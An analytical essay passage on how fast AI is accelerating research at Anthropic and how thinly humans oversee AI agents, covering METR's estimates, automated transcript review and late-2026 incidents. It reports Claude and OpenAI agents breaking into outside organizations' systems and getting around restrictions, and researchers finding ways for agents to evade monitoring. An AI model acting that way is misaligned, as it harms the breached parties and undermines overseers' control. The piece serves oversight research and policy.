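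It isn't clear whether Anthropic would want the number to be high or low, since a high figure would help market Claude but also give governments a reason to intervene. Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several outside organizations access comparable to its own risk assessment teams', and those evaluators would be well placed to produce an independent rating.

### METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic

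AI could lead a quarter of the work without speeding up research if people spent the time they saved on checking. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined the speed directly, and Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarizes its methods. Between August 12 and October 29, METR staff worked inside the company, at the equivalent of about two and a half full-time employees. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models.

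METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how fast the score had risen since October 2025 with its pace between March 2024 and October 2025.

| Basis of the estimate | Speed compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main estimate from the index | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Range across other ways of analyzing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
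| Including models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

Anthropic progressed at 1.9 times the earlier rate, making nearly two years of progress in one. METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its progress, which would make the later rise look too steep. Or its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Mowshowitz adds that the public models alone could support the argument that the pace hadn't changed, apart from one jump. Including unreleased models makes the acceleration much clearer, but outsiders can't test those.

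METR is confident that faster growth in computing power didn't cause the acceleration. It guesses, with substantial uncertainty, that AI is responsible for most of it, perhaps 80%. That is a share of the increase in speed, not of all the research. On the simplest reading, Anthropic now makes 1.9 units of progress in the time it would have taken to make 1 at the old pace. AI contributes about 0.72 of the extra 0.9 units, which is about 38% of current progress, on top of whatever help it was already giving before October 2025.

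This is indirect evidence of augmentation, since people with AI now seem to achieve more than they did when AI contributed less. It can't show synergy, because nobody has measured how fast research would go with AI alone.

Doubling the pace of research also requires more than doubling researchers' productivity, because experiments need computing power as well as people. In a July note, METR (2026) guesses that research would go twice as fast if AI made researchers about 3.5 times as productive. If the same relationship held at higher levels, with progress rising as productivity to the power 0.55, making researchers ten times as productive would speed up research only about 3.6 times.

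The note also explains why companies can't use the amount of AI-written code to measure progress. AI code may take more lines to do the same thing, and AI speeds people up most on minor programs that nobody would have bothered to write before. If a company produces twenty times as many programs but each is worth a tenth as much, their total value only doubles.

### The evidence METR could not publish

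Under its agreement with METR, Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the published assessment. METR says Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was withholding information that could speed up other AI developers. According to Bot Mutiny, the missing material includes estimates of how fast the research methods are improving and details of what might slow progress. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's conclusion that no obvious bottleneck would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but readers can't see the analysis behind it.

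Here the public has to trust METR's judgment, whereas anyone with a computer could rerun the checks on the Riemann proof. METR regards this reliance on trust as less than ideal. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another team might have reached a different conclusion. METR also depends on companies for access and acknowledges that it could lose some of that access by criticizing redactions. It disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and it had a colleague without that conflict review this person's work. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between safety research and making models more capable.

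*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) gives an example of what outsiders can miss. Anthropic's public report in August said that AI had sped up the company's research significantly, but by less than a factor of two. The private version gave a central estimate just below two and described a higher figure as plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. The public wording was accurate, but a reader could easily have taken it to mean a much smaller speedup, such as 1.3.

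The number matters because Anthropic has tied a safety threshold to it in its Responsible Scaling Policy. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Anthropic counts progress as "dramatically accelerated" if capabilities improve twice as fast as in the fastest sustained period before AI contributed much, and if AI is a plausible cause. Before its stock market listing, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but wasn't involved in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already met it.

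METR's estimate has an interval of 1.5 to 2.8, so it doesn't settle whether the true value is above or below the threshold of 2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed their early warning threshold. For now, Anthropic sets the threshold, holds most of the evidence and decides how to treat a borderline result.

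### Research that is hard to score

According to Bot Mutiny, METR found that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely by itself, though researchers at Anthropic described "signs of life". These parts of training are the best-supported example of research that people still lead. In most other areas, there is better evidence about what AI can do than about who makes the decisions.

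AI improves fastest on work that is easy to score. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives the example of CORE-Bench, which tests whether a model can use a published paper's code and data to reproduce its results. AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had nearly mastered the test fifteen months later. A grader only has to compare the model's numbers with the published ones, but a researcher judging whether a new experiment was worth running has no known answer to compare it with.

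In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the best publicly available models complete half of the tasks with checkable answers that would take a skilled person up to 27 hours. This length is doubling about every 3.6 months. Publicly available models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on coding and optimization tasks. They are also improving on tasks that are hard to score. The difficulty of scoring makes this improvement harder to measure, but it is not a reason to expect AI to remain bad at such tasks.

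In November, Epoch AI gave six models ordinary office tasks from its own staff's work. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that none met the standard it expects of an employee, including the two that lead its index of capabilities. We can't infer from one organization's standard how models would do in an AI laboratory, but the result shows that a model can lead on combined benchmark scores and still produce work that an employer wouldn't accept.

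Some evidence suggests that AI systems can exercise taste in research, which people often give as the reason researchers will keep the job of choosing what to study. Chan and colleagues cite an experiment by Wen and others in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would do better on benchmarks, and in some cases outperformed human experts. This was a limited choice, because someone else had supplied the two ideas and decided to compare them by benchmark scores. A laboratory deciding whether to study a new kind of failure in its models must first come up with the candidate ideas and decide how to compare them.

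### Who really makes the decision

Even when a person formally makes a choice, an agent can influence it. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes a trial in which 50 professional analysts used Claude Code for a realistic statistical analysis. Such work requires experts to decide what to measure and how to interpret ambiguous evidence, often with more than one reasonable answer. The researchers randomly assigned which option the agent would favor, and the analysts chose that option 86% of the time.

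Because the agent's preference between the two options was assigned at random, an analyst it didn't influence would match it half the time, whatever the analyst preferred. For the match rate to reach 86%, about 72% of choices would have to follow the agent regardless of what the analyst would otherwise have picked.

Following the agent can be sensible, because both options may be reasonable and the analyst can save effort for decisions that matter more. This differs from the over-reliance in the bird experiment, where people accepted wrong answers. But it still matters for the automation index, because a rater who sees that the analyst approved each choice might call the work collaborative, even though a different random draw would have sent much of it in another direction. And if thousands of researchers use the same model, a slight tendency in that model could affect all their work, whereas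 individual analysts' preferences would partly cancel out.

### From a billion decisions to 50 transcripts

People also still watch the agents, but at this scale they see very little of what the agents do. The figures below come from the second of Anthropic's measurements, with weekly figures converted to monthly ones for comparison.

| Stage | Reported figure | Approximate number per month |
|---|---|---|
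| Decisions that agents made | Over a billion in a month | 1,000,000,000 |
| Decisions that automatic controls blocked | About 1 in 47,000 | 21,000 |
| Transcripts that automated monitoring flagged | About 100,000 a week | 430,000 |
| Transcripts that reached a person | About 50 a week | 220 |

(A transcript is the record of an agent's work and can contain many decisions, so the rows don't measure the same thing.)

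AI therefore makes almost all the decisions about what people see. For each transcript that reaches a person, automated review has handled about 2,000 others that were flagged as suspicious and an unknown number that were not flagged.

If each transcript took ten minutes to read, reading all 100,000 flagged in a week would take more than 400 people working full-time, which is impractical. One person could read the 50 in a little over a working day, and ten full-time reviewers could read 2,400 a week, nearly 50 times as many. Anthropic could afford ten reviewers, so the figure of 50 reflects how far the company relies on its automated review more than how much people can read.

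How well this arrangement works depends on what the automated review misses, which people can't learn from the 50 transcripts they read. Suppose 500 of the 100,000 flagged transcripts contain something a person ought to know about, and the review forwards 50 of those. Every transcript people read is worth their time, so the review appears to work perfectly, but no one reads the other 450.

The readers could look for missed cases by checking a random sample of the transcripts the review dismissed. In this example, only about one in 220 of those is serious, so reading 50 a week would turn up a serious one about once a month, and reading 1,000 would turn up four or five a week. Sampling costs little compared with what the company spends on running the agents, and it would let the company estimate how many cases the review misses. It would be much less useful for finding a single disastrous transcript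 among hundreds of thousands, so the company also needs automatic controls that act before the damage is done.

Chan and colleagues define oversight as understanding the research process and exercising informed control over it. They define the "oversight gap" as the difference between how much oversight the work needs and how much it gets. The number of transcripts people read is part of how much it gets, but to estimate the gap from figures like Anthropic's, we would also need to know how many errors the agents make, how serious they are and how many escape review. The researchers propose checking past work for errors that oversight missed, which they rate as the most laborious of their proposed measures of oversight.

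Automation could also narrow the gap. Agents leave detailed records, and a company can monitor them continuously, which it couldn't reasonably do to its employees. People who no longer have to write code could spend the time on oversight, or on making models more capable, which would increase the oversight needed.

### Why monitoring is hard for people

Psychologists studied people who supervise machines long before AI agents existed. Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which drew on work in industrial plants and aircraft, pointed out that designers automate whatever they can and leave the rest to the operator. The operator must then watch for rare failures, but even motivated people struggle to watch effectively for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happens. An operator who is out of practice must also take over when the machine fails, which is when the work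 is hardest.

Mica Endsley, a former chief scientist of the US Air Force, studied the second problem experimentally. In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995), she and Esin Kiris had people make navigation decisions with the help of a computer system, which then failed. People who had understood less of the situation while the system was working took longer to decide after it failed. This loss of understanding most likely occurred because people had stopped working things out for themselves, and it was smaller when they had kept more control. In a 2017 review, *From Here to Autonomy*, Endsley wrote that the more reliable automation becomes, the less likely its supervisors are to know what they need to know when they have to step in.

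Bainbridge's first problem may affect the readers of Anthropic's transcripts less than it affected plant operators, because readers only receive transcripts in which something seemed unusual, while operators watched dials that rarely showed anything wrong. The problem is more serious for individual users, who approve 93% of the requests Claude Code sends them, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026).

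Endsley's problem is probably worse in the laboratories. A transcript reader starts after the agent has finished and may never have worked on the project. To judge whether a change to a training program was harmless, the reader has to understand that program, and researchers learn this largely by writing and repairing the programs themselves. Chan and colleagues also warn that people who lose hands-on experience could lose the ability to recognize errors. If so, an index that shows Claude leading more of the work is also an early sign that supervision will get harder, even if Claude makes fewer mistakes.

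Endsley's results suggest that people should keep doing some of the research themselves, as pilots practice landing without the autopilot. This would slow the work down, which gives competing companies a reason to skip it. To test whether the practice is worth the delay, a laboratory could have some researchers work one day a week without agents, let others delegate as usual, and after six months compare how many planted errors each group finds.

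### What supervisors learned late in 2026

An AI system can do a lot before a person notices. On July 30, 2026, Anthropic disclosed three cases in which Claude had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The company found the cases by scanning about 141,000 transcripts from tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. Because there were so many transcripts, it used an AI agent to search for the relevant ones.

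Anthropic reports that the agent missed some. Staff discovered this in August, when they were assembling transcripts that METR, an outside organization, needed and found a fourth case among them. The case dated from January, so nobody at Anthropic had known about it for about seven months. The agent had determined what people would examine, and they could not see its mistake in the results, just as they would not see the 450 unread cases in the earlier example.

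Anthropic also ran a far larger sweep, whose first stage covered 481 million records and picked out 9.2 million (about 2%) for closer review, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts*. Reading those at ten minutes each would take one person more than 700 years of full-time work, so Anthropic again used its own models to work out what had happened. Such a search can answer a question that someone has thought to ask. In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described further cases from testing and everyday internal use in which Claude had got around restrictions or submitted a form it shouldn't have. The company considers them much less severe and says the known cases had minimal impact.

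In the other incident, in July 2026, agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI had set up the agents to work in isolation, so the people running the evaluation were wrong about what kind of test it was. METR later investigated how the agents had behaved, reasoned and collaborated. A reader who judges one agent's transcript at a time can easily miss collaboration.

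Two researchers, one from METR and one from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, separately spent three weeks testing how OpenAI monitored its internal agents. They found several ways for an agent to avoid the monitoring as it stood on July 21. They also found that when their tests began, OpenAI wasn't monitoring reinforcement learning runs, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for its results. Those runs could not trigger alerts, so even attentive reviewers could not have learned of problems in them that way.

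OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot" and now monitors every reinforcement learning run and every evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. The company says it has fixed the weaknesses that affected its working systems, but Bot Mutiny notes that METR hasn't verified this. Anthropic made similar changes after its own incidents. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* says the company paused riskier training for several weeks, added automated monitoring to it, and extended monitoring to most other internal uses of its agents. Anthropic designed the new monitor so that training wouldn't reward a model for evading it.

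These changes add a great deal of automated monitoring, so more activity gets checked, but an even smaller share of it reaches a person. This is still an improvement, because an automated check is better than none. But gaps in their monitoring surprised both companies, and a person still needs to ask which activity nobody is monitoring. Outside evaluators did much of that work in these cases. They tested OpenAI's monitoring by looking for ways around it, and Anthropic found its January incident while preparing records for them.

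### Tying the pace of research to supervision

The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that the most advanced models are becoming harder to monitor. This makes it riskier to let research speed up and hope that supervision improves in time. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed that laboratories agree on common limits for their models. Each would promise not to cross a limit until it reached a particular milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behavior.

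One possible measure for the limits is pretraining loss, which is how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), responds to the proposal on the company's behalf in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He writes that laboratories must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight, given how uncertain they are about whether their models have the right aims. He finds loss useful in research but points out that it isn't affected by the second stage, reinforcement learning, in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. A company could therefore stay within a limit on loss while its agents became much better at leading research.

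The milestones for supervision would be harder to define than the limits. A company could report that it monitors every agent and has people read 50 transcripts a week, and still not know how many serious cases it misses. A more useful milestone would require outside evaluators to plant serious cases among the agents' transcripts and measure how many reach a person and how quickly.
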